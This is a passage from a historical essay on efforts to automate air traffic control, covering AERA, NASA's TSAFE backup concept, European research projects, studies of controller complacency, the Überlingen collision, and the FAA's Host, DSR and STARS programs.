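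David Spencer of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory described a more ambitious project at the same workshop. It had just begun, and its aim was to find out whether an expert system could control traffic entirely by itself. His group planned to test the system on training exercises from the Boston en route center, and had obtained the ten easiest of the 18. The first version would handle only high-altitude traffic and ignore weather and radar failures. Spencer also thought engineers who knew an algorithm for a task should generally prefer it to artificial intelligence.

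Speed was another limit. Elias's team wrote a program that could check five rules against three aircraft once a second. They wrote their own because Elias had looked at eight existing programs for building expert systems and found none suitable. Most needed all the facts before reasoning began, whereas a radar supplies new ones every few seconds. Some could not do arithmetic with the facts, and none could automatically apply a rule about "two aircraft and an airport" to every possible combination of aircraft and airports.

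Elias thought a practical system would need 35 to 50 rules and have to handle 10 to 15 aircraft. If every rule is applied to every pair of aircraft, five rules and three aircraft require 15 checks, while 50 rules and 15 aircraft require 5,250. He doubted that his computer would be fast enough.

Faster computers have since removed that obstacle, but they did not solve the problem of checking the rules. Elias and his colleague John Pararas explained in the Transportation Research Board's volume that nobody could fully specify in advance how such a system would behave. Their worst case was a program that gave advice about one aircraft using data from another on a similar path, because the advice might look reasonable. They worried less about a program that crashed or found no answer, because the controller would notice. They suggested that separate teams write independent versions of the software,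 but thought engineers had barely begun to learn how to do this.

The argument about controllers' trust also applied mainly to advisory tools. Elias himself noted that in a fully automatic system, which AERA was meant to become, it might not matter much if advice seemed strange to a controller. Expert systems were therefore a plausible way to improve AERA 1 and AERA 2, but their supporters had not shown that software following rules gathered from controllers could separate more traffic than the controllers could.

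### NASA's Advanced Airspace Concept

Erzberger revived the idea of full automation at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. His 2004 paper presented the Advanced Airspace Concept, a design meant to let the airspace hold two to three times as much traffic. He argued that a controller can safely watch about 15 aircraft in a sector, and that the FAA could not keep making sectors smaller. He expected advisory tools to bring only small gains because the controller would still have to make every decision. An earlier study had found that the separation rules alone would allow several times the existing traffic, so the limit was the controller's workload.

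The main program, the Automated Trajectory Server, would look for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and send new trajectories directly to aircraft by data link. Pilots could ask it for a different route or altitude. If the request caused a conflict, it would offer the nearest alternative, which the pilot could accept or refuse. Controllers would manage traffic flow around storms and look after aircraft with failed equipment. They would also have to submit their own changes to the server, because otherwise a controller and a pilot might each arrange a safe change without knowing about the other's.

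So far this closely resembles AERA 3. The important difference is how Erzberger dealt with software errors. He expected the server to need more than a million lines of code, about as many as ISSS, the workstation software that IBM had failed to finish. Before such a program could control aircraft alone, engineers would have to establish rigorously how reliable it was and where it might fail. Erzberger considered this "not feasible for a code as large and complex" as the server's.

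He proposed adding a second program small enough to check. He called it the Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment, or TSAFE, and estimated that it would need about 20,000 lines of code, at most a fiftieth of the server's. It would run on separate computers, share no software with the server, and look only three or four minutes ahead. The short time frame would also avoid much of the uncertainty, because a 10-knot wind error moves an aircraft only half a mile in three minutes.

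TSAFE would predict two paths for each aircraft: the one in its flight plan, and the one it would follow if it kept its current speed and direction. For every pair of aircraft, it would then check all four combinations of paths. Suppose one aircraft is descending and should level off 1,000 feet above another. Their flight plans do not conflict, but if the first aircraft keeps descending, they will lose separation almost at once. TSAFE can warn of this before it happens. Erzberger reports that some of the most severe incidents in the records began this way, often after a misunderstanding between pilot and controller.

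If the server had not resolved a conflict by one or two minutes before the loss of separation, TSAFE would act, usually by instructing an aircraft to change heading or altitude. Its solutions would be free of conflicts for only about four minutes, and it would not guide the aircraft back to its route. The server was supposed to do that once it recovered. If the server stayed down, TSAFE would keep issuing new short-term instructions.

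Erzberger's team had already tested TSAFE's detection on recordings of real incidents. It would have given earlier warnings than the FAA's existing conflict alert and missed fewer conflicts. Checking more paths can produce more false alarms, but Erzberger found these were not a serious problem for predictions up to three minutes ahead. The team could not tell from the recordings whether TSAFE would have resolved the incidents safely, because the recorded aircraft could not respond to its instructions.

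The two programs were not completely independent either. Both would use the same surveillance data and send their messages by data link, although the design included a slower backup link. Erzberger had not settled exactly when control should pass from the server to TSAFE, which he called a crucial design issue. TSAFE could interfere with a better solution if it stepped in too early, or might have no safe solution left if it waited too long.

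Erzberger expected the benefits to come in two stages:

| | First version | Mature version |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft equipment | Data link and existing navigation systems | Flight computers that follow a path precisely in space and time |
| Increase in capacity | 0–30%, depending on how many aircraft have data link | 100–200% |
| Increase in controller productivity | 10–30% | Over 100% |
| Reduction in controllers' separation errors | 50% | 90% |

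These are projections. The 90 percent figure rests on a safety study at Lincoln Laboratory, which listed the ways the mature system could fail and estimated how often each would lead to a collision. It found collisions would be considerably rarer than in the existing system. But some of its inputs were assumptions about future air traffic, and Erzberger wrote that nobody could give a definite answer without more development and testing.

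He wanted to introduce the automation in stages. In an early stage, the server would issue each change at least six minutes before it took effect, so that a controller could cancel any that interfered with other plans, much as in the veto mode planned for AERA. A later stage would give the software control of all traffic above a certain altitude, such as 37,000 feet. Most aircraft that high are cruising, and the FAA could limit entry mainly to aircraft with data link.

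The concept never became an operational system. When Erzberger wrote his paper, engineers still had to build the full server and test both programs in simulations and in the field. The FAA's plans did not allow a computer to send instructions affecting separation without a controller's explicit approval, and he accepted that the agency and the airlines would have to decide whether to change this. Most of the gain in capacity also depended on airlines installing better flight computers, so the largest benefits would have come last, as with AAS.

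### Simulations at two and three times normal traffic

In the late 2000s, researchers at NASA Ames tested the idea by having controllers work simulated high-altitude sectors at normal, double and triple traffic. In some runs the controllers resolved conflicts by hand, in others they used solutions suggested by the computer, and in others the software resolved conflicts itself and sent the changes by data link.

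As traffic increased, controllers working by hand had more trouble keeping aircraft apart, but the software could still resolve most conflicts. This is much stronger evidence than anything AERA produced, because it shows a computer can handle routine separation in traffic that people can't manage with existing methods. Conflicts that appeared at short notice were still difficult, especially when aircraft were climbing or descending.

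A simulation can also make the computer's job easier than it would be in service. The researchers decide how reliably the simulated aircraft receive messages and follow instructions, and how unpredictable the wind is. The results therefore support automated separation for equipped aircraft in high-altitude airspace, but they can't establish how often the system would fail over millions of real flights. How well the controllers could supervise the software is a separate problem.

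### Europe's attempts

Eurocontrol, the European organization for air traffic management, had its own plan for full automation, called ARC2000. Eurocontrol's experimental center in France developed it from the late 1980s. It was meant to produce conflict-free trajectories for en route traffic without a controller working out each one. ARC2000 treated a planned flight as a tube through space and time. The aircraft had to stay inside its tube, and the computer would fit each new flight around the tubes it had already assigned.

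This turns a problem with many aircraft into a series of smaller ones, but later flights have to work around earlier ones, even when moving an earlier flight would be better overall. The tubes also have to be long enough to allow for errors. An aircraft that doesn't correct for a 10-knot wind error may be ten miles ahead of or behind its planned position after an hour. Its tube would have to be 20 miles long, and at 480 knots it would block a crossing point for two and a half minutes. Better flight computers could shorten the tube by adjusting the aircraft's speed, but most airliners of the time did not have them.

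ARC2000 remained a research project, but some of its methods went into a tool that showed controllers which maneuvers would be free of conflicts and let them choose. The tool became part of PHARE, a joint program that Eurocontrol and several national research centers ran from 1989 to 1999.

PHARE was a research program that aimed to show how air traffic control might work if aircraft and ground computers could agree on a precise trajectory by data link. An aircraft's flight computer would send a proposed path with a time for each point, and the ground system would check it and negotiate changes. The researchers tested this in three large demonstrations, covering en route traffic, arrivals and then several phases of flight together. Controllers stayed in charge throughout, so PHARE tested the data exchange and planning tools that full automation would need, but not full automation itself.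 It was never meant to deliver an operational system, and using its methods in service would have required new equipment in both aircraft and control centers.

iFly, a research project funded by the European Union from 2007 to 2011, moved the decisions into the cockpit. Aircraft in en route airspace would broadcast their positions and intentions, and each crew would use onboard software to stay clear of the others, with no controller separating them. The project aimed to handle three to six times the European traffic of 2005. A central computer could no longer bring down the whole system, but every aircraft would need compatible equipment, and each would depend on what the others were broadcasting.

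The researchers estimated the risk by running very large numbers of simulated encounters, including rare combinations of equipment failures and human delays. The encouraging results suggest that very dense traffic does not necessarily require central control, but the estimates depend on the model's assumptions about failures. iFly never went beyond a concept. Putting it into service would have meant equipping whole fleets and moving responsibility for separation from controllers to pilots.

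TRACT, short for "trajectory adjustment through constraint of time", gave software a much smaller decision. It was a project within SESAR, the program to modernize Europe's air traffic management. The software would find conflicts early and remove them by giving an aircraft a time to pass a certain point, without a controller's active involvement. In the wind example, it might set the eastbound aircraft's arrival at the crossing 23 seconds later, and the pilot would slow down slightly.

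The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2015) covers TRACT and two tools that advise controllers. It rates them by technology readiness level, a scale from 1 (researchers have observed the basic principles) to 9 (the technology is proven in service).

| Tool | How far ahead it looks | Who decides | Level at start | Level at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid for the controller who separates en route traffic | 5–10 minutes | Controller | 2 | 6 |
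| Aid for the controller who plans en route traffic | 20–30 minutes | Controller | 2 | 4 |
| TRACT | Not specified | Software | 2 | 3 |

In a realistic simulation of German airspace, the first tool reduced controllers' work and gave them a better picture of the traffic. The controllers trusted it, and the project considered it ready for industrial development. For TRACT, the SESAR Joint Undertaking lists only that the project defined technical requirements. TRACT's low level therefore shows that the work was at an early stage, not that TRACT had failed a test.

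The project also found that the advisory tools still showed controllers too many unwanted conflicts. It concluded that better trajectory prediction, using wind data and the aircraft's own forecast of its path, was essential to reducing them. Neumann had described much the same trade-off in 1985. It would apply to TRACT too, but TRACT's mistakes could be fairly minor. If the computer acted on a false alarm, an aircraft might fly a few knots slower for twenty minutes, as long as the software had checked the new timing against the surrounding traffic.

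## Could a human supervisor catch the machine's mistakes?

AERA's designers accepted that the software would sometimes fail and expected controllers to step in when it did. *Technology and the Future Evolution of the ATC System* describes this as management by exception, in which controllers would intervene only when the software could not reliably resolve a conflict. Controllers would no longer have to picture the overall traffic pattern, but without that picture they would struggle to notice when something was wrong.

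OTA wrote that the design would have to hold the controller's attention and give the controller enough information to deal promptly with anything unusual. Critics doubted that any design could do this for long.

### RAND's alternative

*Scenarios for evolution of air traffic control* (Wesson, 1981), a RAND report for the FAA, compared AERA with an alternative called shared control. The objection to AERA was that it took controllers out of routine decisions and then depended on a very complex system to fail safely without them. The better that system worked, the more complacent its human managers would become and the less often they would question it, so a failure would be more likely to go unnoticed.

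Under shared control, controllers would keep making the minute-by-minute decisions and pass parts of the work to separate computer aids. The FAA could introduce these aids one at a time. If the conflict-detection aid failed, the controller would lose a tool but still know the traffic situation.

In practice, shared control looks much like AERA 1, in which the computer found conflicts and the controller resolved them. The FAA saw AERA 1 as a step towards automatic control, but shared control would keep the controller in charge permanently. Traffic could then grow only as far as controllers could keep up with it, so most of the labor savings the FAA hoped for would disappear. RAND's claim about complacency was also a prediction, since nobody had a working AERA to observe.

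Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made a more general version of the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the tasks the designers don't know how to automate. Those people are usually left to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and they do both badly.

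People can't watch closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. They also have trouble judging a decision that the machine makes faster and from more information than they could. To take over, a supervisor needs skills that fade without use and knowledge of what is happening at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran industrial plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor taking over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get little practice.

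Much of her evidence came from industrial plants, where operators can often shut the process down while they work out what went wrong. Controllers can't stop aircraft in midair, so they have even less time.

### Taking over by hand

OTA's warning about computer failures drew on experiments that NASA and the FAA ran at the Ames Research Center in 1971. Controllers and pilots handled heavy simulated traffic approaching an airport, using two kinds of navigation aid. One guided aircraft along a three-dimensional path, and the other also gave them a time to reach each checkpoint.

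With the timed version, pilots' arrival times at a checkpoint varied by about 30 seconds instead of four minutes. Voice messages fell by more than half, and the system handled about 25 percent more aircraft. But at the higher traffic levels, controllers found it harder to adjust to an emergency and restore the flow afterwards. They asked for more automated help with both.

OTA inferred from this that there may be a point of no return, beyond which only another automated system can back up an automated one. The experiments are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because they tested navigation aids for short-takeoff aircraft and controllers still made the decisions. But a simple calculation also supports it.

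Suppose software handles 30 aircraft in a sector, twice the number that Erzberger thought a controller could safely watch. The software fails, and the controller has to give each pilot one instruction by radio. At ten seconds per aircraft, including the pilot's reply, this takes five minutes, plus the time needed to work out the instructions. In five minutes each jet covers 40 nautical miles, so two jets flying towards each other from 80 nautical miles apart would meet.

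The backup clearances that AERA's planners wanted to store at other sites were a partial answer. But as OTA had said, controllers would then depend on a second automated system to make the job manageable. OTA also pointed out that this makes safety depend more on the designers' work in advance and less on a controller's ability to make up for the designers' mistakes.

### What happened when people watched a screen

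In *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists on a Laboratory Radar Monitoring Task* (1982), Thackray and Touchstone of the FAA's Civil Aeromedical Institute tested whether people would become complacent. They had 16 experienced controllers spend two hours watching a simulated radar screen with 16 aircraft. The controllers pressed a button whenever an aircraft showed an altitude outside set limits, which happened 20 times an hour.

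Half of the controllers then corrected the altitude themselves. The others were to correct it only if the computer did not, but the computer always did. The controllers backing up the computer took longer on average to notice the changes, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Each group missed only one change in the whole experiment.

The controllers and a comparison group of students both slowed down in the last half hour. The controllers were faster throughout and missed fewer changes, but they slowed by a similar amount, so experience didn't prevent the slowdown. The researchers suggested that about 90 minutes may be the longest that people can keep up an even level of attention on such a task.

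With eight people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large effect of complacency. The researchers also noted that controllers who corrected the altitudes themselves already had a rather passive job, so the experiment compared two kinds of monitoring. And because the computer never failed, nobody had to take over from it.

In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 university students watch 16 aircraft on two routes for two hours and look for conflicts, which were pairs at the same altitude on the same route. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced the conflicts. These students knew that it would miss a few and that they were its backup. The experimenters made it miss two, one about 15 minutes into the session and one near the end.

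| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the conflicts that the aid missed | 35 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Average time to detect the early one | 28.2 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| Average time to detect the late one | 26.0 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

The students with the aid found almost as many of these conflicts as the others did. They took twice as long to find the early one, but by the end the students without the aid had slowed down too, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance. The researchers had instead predicted that the aid would do more harm as the session went on. Both groups were equally quick to notice when an aircraft's altitude reading disappeared, so the students with the aid had apparently kept scanning the screen.

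This is evidence against the strongest claims about complacency. But the aid failed once an hour on average, missing two of the 24 pairs that appeared during the session. A system that failed this often could not have controlled traffic. The students also had nothing else to do and had just learned that the aid was fallible.

Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman, at the Catholic University of America, ran simulations with working controllers and more realistic traffic. In a 2001 study, they compared controllers who directed the traffic with controllers who only monitored it while pilots chose their own routes. In heavy traffic, those who only monitored were worse at detecting conflicts.

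In experiments from 2005, controllers used an aid that predicted conflicts. When it worked, they detected conflicts better and had a lower mental workload. When it missed a conflict, they were less likely to detect it than when they had no aid. Eye tracking suggested a reason, since only the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar screen less often with the aid than without it.

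Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), found that people become complacent mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, which may explain why the students in 1989 did fairly well. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't remove it. Organizational changes may help more. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found in three case studies that organizations can reduce overreliance on automation, but that mishaps remain possible, especially when people are under stress.

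### One bad clearance in 167 hours

None of these experiments lasted long enough to test veto mode, in which a clearance goes to the aircraft unless the controller objects in time. The following invented example shows what the controller's job would involve.

Software in one sector issues 60 clearances an hour. It displays each one for 30 seconds and then sends it. One clearance in 10,000 is bad, meaning that it would cause a loss of separation. The controller will therefore see a bad one about every

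10,000 / 60 = 167 hours.

A controller who spends 25 hours a week at the screen would see one of the machine's mistakes roughly every seven weeks, with nearly 10,000 correct clearances in between. The students in 1989 had to catch a failure once an hour, so this controller would get about 1/167 as much practice.

At 20 seconds each, checking every clearance would take the controller 20 minutes an hour. But clearances would not arrive evenly. If they came at random, about 9 percent, or about five an hour, would be followed by at least two more within 30 seconds. The controller could not then spend 20 seconds on each before the timers ran out. This would tend to happen in complicated traffic, when mistakes might also be more likely.

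In those 30 seconds, the controller also has to notice the problem, decide that the software is wrong and press the key. In the 1989 experiment, the students with the aid took an average of 28 seconds just to notice the early conflict, and some took far longer. The comparison is rough because the students were searching a whole screen, whereas veto mode would draw the controller's attention to one clearance. But the controller would still have to compare that clearance with all the surrounding traffic to know whether it was safe.

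Controllers would also make mistakes. If they wrongly objected to 1 percent of the good clearances, they would stop about 100 good ones for every bad one. A controller whose objections are wrong 99 percent of the time will soon learn to object less. *Flight to the Future*, from the National Academies, distinguishes trusting a system too much from trusting it too little. In this example, controllers who tried to correct for too little trust could easily end up with too much.

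Some mistakes would be almost impossible to see. For example, if someone forgot to make a flight-plan entry, the software could base its clearance on the wrong route, and the controller would check that clearance against a display showing the same wrong route. Other pilots can hear instructions over voice radio and might notice a wrong one, but data link would send it to only one aircraft.

It doesn't follow that better software would make the system more dangerous. Here are four combinations of software and supervisor:

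| Bad clearances from the software | Share the controller stops | Bad clearances that reach an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0% | 1 in 100,000 |

If a controller had been catching 90 percent of the software's mistakes, and the software became ten times more reliable but the controller stopped paying attention altogether, passengers would be as safe as before. They would be twice as safe if the controller still caught half of the mistakes. The danger is that an agency might plan on its controllers still catching 90 percent. It would then expect one bad clearance in a million to get through, when the true figure might be five or ten times higher.

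Errors that one controller rarely sees would also be common across a country. If 500 sectors worked like this for 12 hours a day, the software would issue 360,000 clearances a day, and 36 of them would be bad. Controllers who caught 90 percent of the bad ones would miss three or four a day. Most of these would probably not end in a collision, because aircraft have other protections, but no air traffic agency would accept such a rate. The software would have to make far fewer errors before anyone could use it, which would give its supervisors even less practice at catching them.

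Approval mode, in which nothing happens until the controller agrees, avoids sending a bad clearance by default. But when the controller is too busy to respond, the conflict stays unresolved, even though in this example the software's solution would have been right 9,999 times out of 10,000. This is a good argument for veto mode, as long as the software is that reliable.

### The National Research Council's answer

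In its 1998 study, the National Research Council gave separate ratings to gathering information, making decisions and carrying out the action. The last could only be rated manual or automatic.

For the two converging airliners at 33,000 feet, the computer could handle as much of the information gathering as possible, including collecting the radar data, predicting the paths, and displaying how certain the conflict was. At most, it could then recommend a single turn. The controller would speak the clearance or send it by hand, and the council expected this step to encourage controllers to review the recommendation. It also wanted the pilot to load any data link instruction into the aircraft's flight computer deliberately, as another human check.

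The more the computer narrows the choice, the more important it is for a person to carry out the action, which is the reverse of what designers might expect. Veto mode breaks this rule because it offers a single option and sends it if the controller does nothing.

The council left open the option of more automation for risky tasks, but only if designers prevented controllers from losing their vigilance, awareness of the traffic, skills and teamwork. Designers would also have to counteract complacency and provide a way to recover from failure.

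To assess recovery, the council compared the time available with the time people need to respond. More automation can reduce the time available by letting more aircraft into the same airspace, and can slow responses by leaving controllers less practiced at handling them. The council warned planners that average and worst-case response times can lead to very different conclusions. In the 1989 experiment, for example, students with the aid averaged 28 seconds on the early conflict, but the standard deviation was 19 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses. A safety margin based on the average would have been too short for many of them.

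The council's most demanding recommendation was that recovery should not depend on skills likely to degrade. Taken strictly, this rules out manual control as the backup for a system that normally makes all the decisions. But the council allowed manual recovery if controllers kept up their skills through regular training. It also suggested letting them adjust the level of automation to their workload, so they could do more by hand when traffic was light.

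A controller can press a send key out of habit, and the council's recommendations included no measurement of how many mistakes the manual step would catch. Its advice also keeps a person involved in every risky clearance, which limits how much traffic one controller can handle. The council accepted this limit because it thought nobody could be sure the software would cope. As it had argued in its 1997 study, no designer can foresee every situation, so the system would still need human experience and judgment.

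### Giving the supervisor a different job

Supporters of full automation could answer that checking clearances one by one is the wrong job for a person. Klein's *Human Air Traffic Management Role in a Highly Automated Air Traffic System* describes MITRE research on an alternative, in which the person would be a traffic manager instead of a backup controller. The research was part of a program that studied whether automation could combine separating aircraft with managing traffic flow in a system for 2010 and beyond.

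With a line of storms approaching, for example, a traffic manager might decide to send half the flights north and half south, and to hold some on the ground. Software would work out separate paths for the flights. The manager's decisions would take effect over tens of minutes, which leaves time to notice a poor one and change it. Making these decisions would also keep the manager busy with the traffic, so attention would be less of a problem than in veto mode.

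The job would also suit people better. According to the National Research Council, controllers who have accurate information that stays in view can clearly outperform automation at problems that need creativity or knowledge from distantly related fields. Deciding how to use a gap in a storm is more like these problems than checking whether two aircraft will pass five miles apart is.

But a traffic manager would not catch a bad clearance or stay practiced at separating aircraft by hand. The software would have to separate aircraft safely without a human check, perhaps backed by an independent program like the one Erzberger proposed. This role is more realistic because it requires less of the supervisor, but it makes proving the software safe more important. MITRE had no detailed prototype of the role by 1994, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

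### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both planes, which were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. He noticed the conflict less than a minute before they collided.

He told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance systems on the two aircraft instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. These systems, called TCAS, work independently of ground control. Each detects nearby aircraft by their transponders and coordinates with the other aircraft's unit so that one climbs while the other descends.

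The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend, and the controller repeated his instruction, so they kept descending. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after TCAS issued its orders. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have missed each other.

The controller did not know what TCAS had ordered. TCAS did not send its instructions to his screen, and he didn't hear the Boeing's crew report that they were descending. TCAS also had no information about his order, which would have been reasonable if the Boeing had stayed level, as he thought it would.

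He was also covering two workstations alone because his colleague was resting, a practice that the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide had tolerated for years. Maintenance on the radar system had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen, and the main telephone lines were out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict coming and tried to call him but could not get through.

The German accident investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev crew's documents could be read as giving the controller priority over TCAS. Investigators already knew of this danger from a case in Japan 17 months earlier, when two airliners nearly collided after a crew followed a controller's order to descend instead of a TCAS order to climb.

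The accident suggests that a person's power to intervene can be dangerous if the person can't see what the machine is doing. It is weaker evidence for the broader claim, sometimes made, that people should not overrule machines. The same problem could have arisen in AERA 3 if a controller had overridden a clearance just as the separate backup program was sending another. Erzberger's design dealt with part of this problem by requiring controllers to submit their changes to the server.

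In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets the rules for international flights, began requiring pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite.

### Who is answerable?

Lipps and Swedish gave the controller ultimate responsibility in AERA 3, even though the software would act without approval. Charles Billings, a NASA researcher on aviation safety, thought such an arrangement was wrong in principle. According to Dekker's *Human-centred automation for ATM* (2014), Billings argued that a person responsible for safety must have full authority over the automation. He also thought controllers had to be actively involved, know what the automation was doing, and be able to predict its behavior.

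A controller in AERA 3 formally had full authority because they could override any clearance, but that power is of little use to someone who has no realistic chance of knowing when to use it. In the invented example, the supervisor has 30 seconds to find one mistake among 10,000 clearances, and AERA 3 would not even have waited for an objection.

Automation that only advises is less of a problem. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teams in Aviation* describes AI in aviation so far as "just more automation", because a pilot or controller remains in command. Full automation would be different, because the people who designed, tested and decided to use the software would have the most influence over a clearance.

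The law can make it harder to hold those people to account. In the United States, people can sue the federal government for a controller's negligence, but not for an agency's policy judgments. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this protection for policy judgments to the way the FAA certified aircraft. After an accident under AERA 3, the victims' lawyers might therefore have had good reason to blame the controller for failing to object, even if the real mistake was relying on the controller at all.

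Swiss prosecutors pursued the controller's superiors after the Überlingen crash. In 2007 a court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide. It gave three of them suspended prison sentences, fined the fourth, and acquitted four other employees. The controller never stood trial, because a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash killed him in 2004.

Under the current international rules on TCAS, authority and responsibility pass to the cockpit together, usually for less than a minute. Once a pilot leaves a clearance to follow TCAS, the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the maneuver. The controller becomes responsible again when the aircraft returns to its clearance, or when the crew reports that the conflict is over and accepts a new clearance. AERA 3 would have taken most decisions away from controllers for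 the whole flight but still held them responsible.

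## Did building the system in smaller pieces work better?

The FAA considered replacing its computers in smaller pieces long before AAS collapsed. By 1982 there was wide agreement that the IBM 9020s in the en route centers had to go, but not on the order of the work. *Technology and the Future Evolution of the ATC System* set out three strategies:

| Strategy | What the FAA would do | Main attraction | Main risk |
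|---|---|---|---|
| Total replacement | Keep the 9020s until new hardware and new software are both ready | A fresh design without the old weaknesses | No relief for more than eight years |
| Hardware first | Move the existing programs to a faster computer | Relief within three to five years | Having paid for one new computer, the FAA may not get money for another |
| Software first | Split the existing programs into separate functions, then move them to other computers one by one | The FAA can choose computers that suit the software | The programs may be too entangled to split |

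The FAA also had a cheaper option for the ten centers that faced a shortage of computing capacity. It could upgrade the slower 9020s to a model that was 2.5 times as fast, as it had already done at its Jacksonville center. It estimated that the upgrade would cost $32 million to $40 million and put off traffic delays until 1996.

The FAA instead decided to put new hardware into all 20 centers and then replace the software and workstations, which in effect made the hardware a step towards total replacement. In its *Review of the FAA 1982 National Airspace System Plan* (1982), OTA was not persuaded by the FAA's reasons for rejecting the upgrade. The experts OTA consulted disagreed sharply about whether buying a computer first would restrict the design of the later system.

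### The Host computer

The new computer, called Host, had to run programs written for the 9020. This was hard because the 9020 had some unique instructions and air traffic software is sensitive to how long each operation takes. According to the FAA, IBM ran the acceptance tests between September 1985 and November 1986. In July 1986 GAO reported that performance testing was late and that the FAA expected the last delivery in December 1987. Nelson says the changeover was complete by 1989, a few years later than optimists in 1982 had hoped. Host worked, and it gave the centers the capacity they needed.

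FAA Administrator J. Lynn Helms told Congress in March 1982 that a delay of one, two or three years in rewriting the software would be tolerable, because the new machine would have ten times the processing capability. GAO's *Review of the Federal Aviation Administration's Response to Chairman Jack Brooks' Letter* (1982) argued that with so much spare capacity, the FAA would have no incentive to rewrite the programs. Other agencies that had bought hardware first had often never rewritten their software. MITRE had already concluded that the old programs were near the end of their useful life and would be a very poor base for more automation.

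GAO was right. The FAA had planned to have new software running between 1988 and 1991, but it canceled the segment of AAS that would have replaced Host. In 1999 it replaced Host's hardware again and kept the old programs. The new servers were five times faster than the mainframes of 1987 and one-seventh the size, according to GCN (1999). The FAA finished the work on schedule, before the end of the year. Auditors then counted 28 Host outages, none of them caused by the new hardware or its software. The old programs stayed in service until the 2010s.

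Helms had also justified his choice as a fallback in case the new software ran into trouble. Host's spare capacity, which had let the FAA put off the rewrite, also let the centers carry on when AAS collapsed in 1994. If the FAA had waited for a total replacement, they would still have been using the 9020s.

### New workstations, same functions

After 1994 the FAA turned ISSS, the workstation segment of AAS, into a smaller project called Display System Replacement (DSR). DSR would replace the controllers' screens, the equipment that drove them and the network in each en route center. Host would keep supplying the data.

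With DSR, the FAA gave up several of its earlier plans, according to GAO. The system would copy the existing workstations more closely and keep paper flight strips, because electronic ones were too difficult and expensive to develop. It would not include a separate training system that reproduced the whole control room. The FAA also dropped the idea that if one of 23 large facilities failed, the other 22 could take over its traffic. Instead, it gave each facility its own backup.

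The project went to plan. The FAA budgeted about $1 billion for the equipment and aimed to have it running at all 20 centers by May 2000. In October 1999, GAO reported that the FAA had developed the system within its estimated cost and schedule and delivered it to every center. The FAA dedicated the last installation in 2000 and put the cost at $1.05 billion.

Controllers needed time to get used to even this modest change. Managers at some centers increased the distance between aircraft while controllers learned the new equipment, and the extra spacing combined with bad weather to cause delays. The FAA then discussed the remaining dates with the airlines and revised its schedule for the Boston center, which was to begin limited use in October 1999 and switch fully in January 2000.

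DSR was on time by a schedule the FAA set after AAS had failed. The first DSR site was due almost five years after the date in the 1988 contract for the first new workstations. DSR also reused a good part of the ISSS software. The project shows that the FAA could finish a reduced system on a realistic schedule when much of the code already existed. It is weaker evidence about what the FAA could have done without existing code.

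### The terminal system

The radar rooms near airports got a separate project, the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS). The FAA ordered it from Raytheon in September 1996 and meant to save time by adapting a product that already existed. Its budget was close to that of DSR, but the results were very different:

| | Plan in 1996 | Position in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of development and equipment | $940 million | $1,460 million |
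| Number of systems | 172 | 50 |
| Cost per system | $5.5 million | $29.2 million |

The last row is the cost divided by the number of systems. It overstates how much the price of each system rose, because the FAA had to pay for development no matter how many it installed. But it shows how little of the original plan the larger budget would buy.

GAO's testimony of March 1998 shows how the project went wrong. Raytheon had planned for its programmers to produce 240 lines of code per person per month, and they were averaging 130. The estimated amount of new code had also grown by 50 percent. Together these meant that the programming would take

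1.5 × 240 / 130 = 2.8 times as much work as planned,

if the pace did not improve.

Controllers then reviewed the equipment and raised 98 concerns about how they would work with it. One was that a pull-down menu covered the aircraft on the screen. The ten controllers who reviewed AERA 1 had found similar gaps in a paper specification, which was easy to change, but this time the contractor had already built the displays.

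In its 2004 review, GAO blamed much of the cost growth on requirements creep. It also noted that the Department of Defense, which was buying STARS for military airfields, found the initial version satisfactory. The product worked, but not in the way the FAA's controllers needed. Buying off the shelf saves money only if the buyer can use the product more or less unchanged, and the FAA had not established that it could before signing the contract.

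Dividing STARS into stages also created work. In October 1997 the FAA added an early version that would combine the new workstations with the old terminal software, to put something into service sooner at Washington's National Airport. That version needed its own tests. In January 1998 it had 80 unresolved trouble reports and the next version had 213. The FAA put off testing the next version to concentrate on the early one.

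STARS eventually replaced the old terminal systems. By 2016, twenty years after ordering it, the FAA had installed it at the 11 busiest radar rooms. But AIN's *DOT IG* (2018) reports that the Inspector General still found problems with the transition. Nelson, who worked in the FAA's terminal automation department until 2011, thinks leaving the largest sites until last was too cautious, because it kept 1970s technology running where traffic was heaviest.

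### The part of AERA that reached controllers

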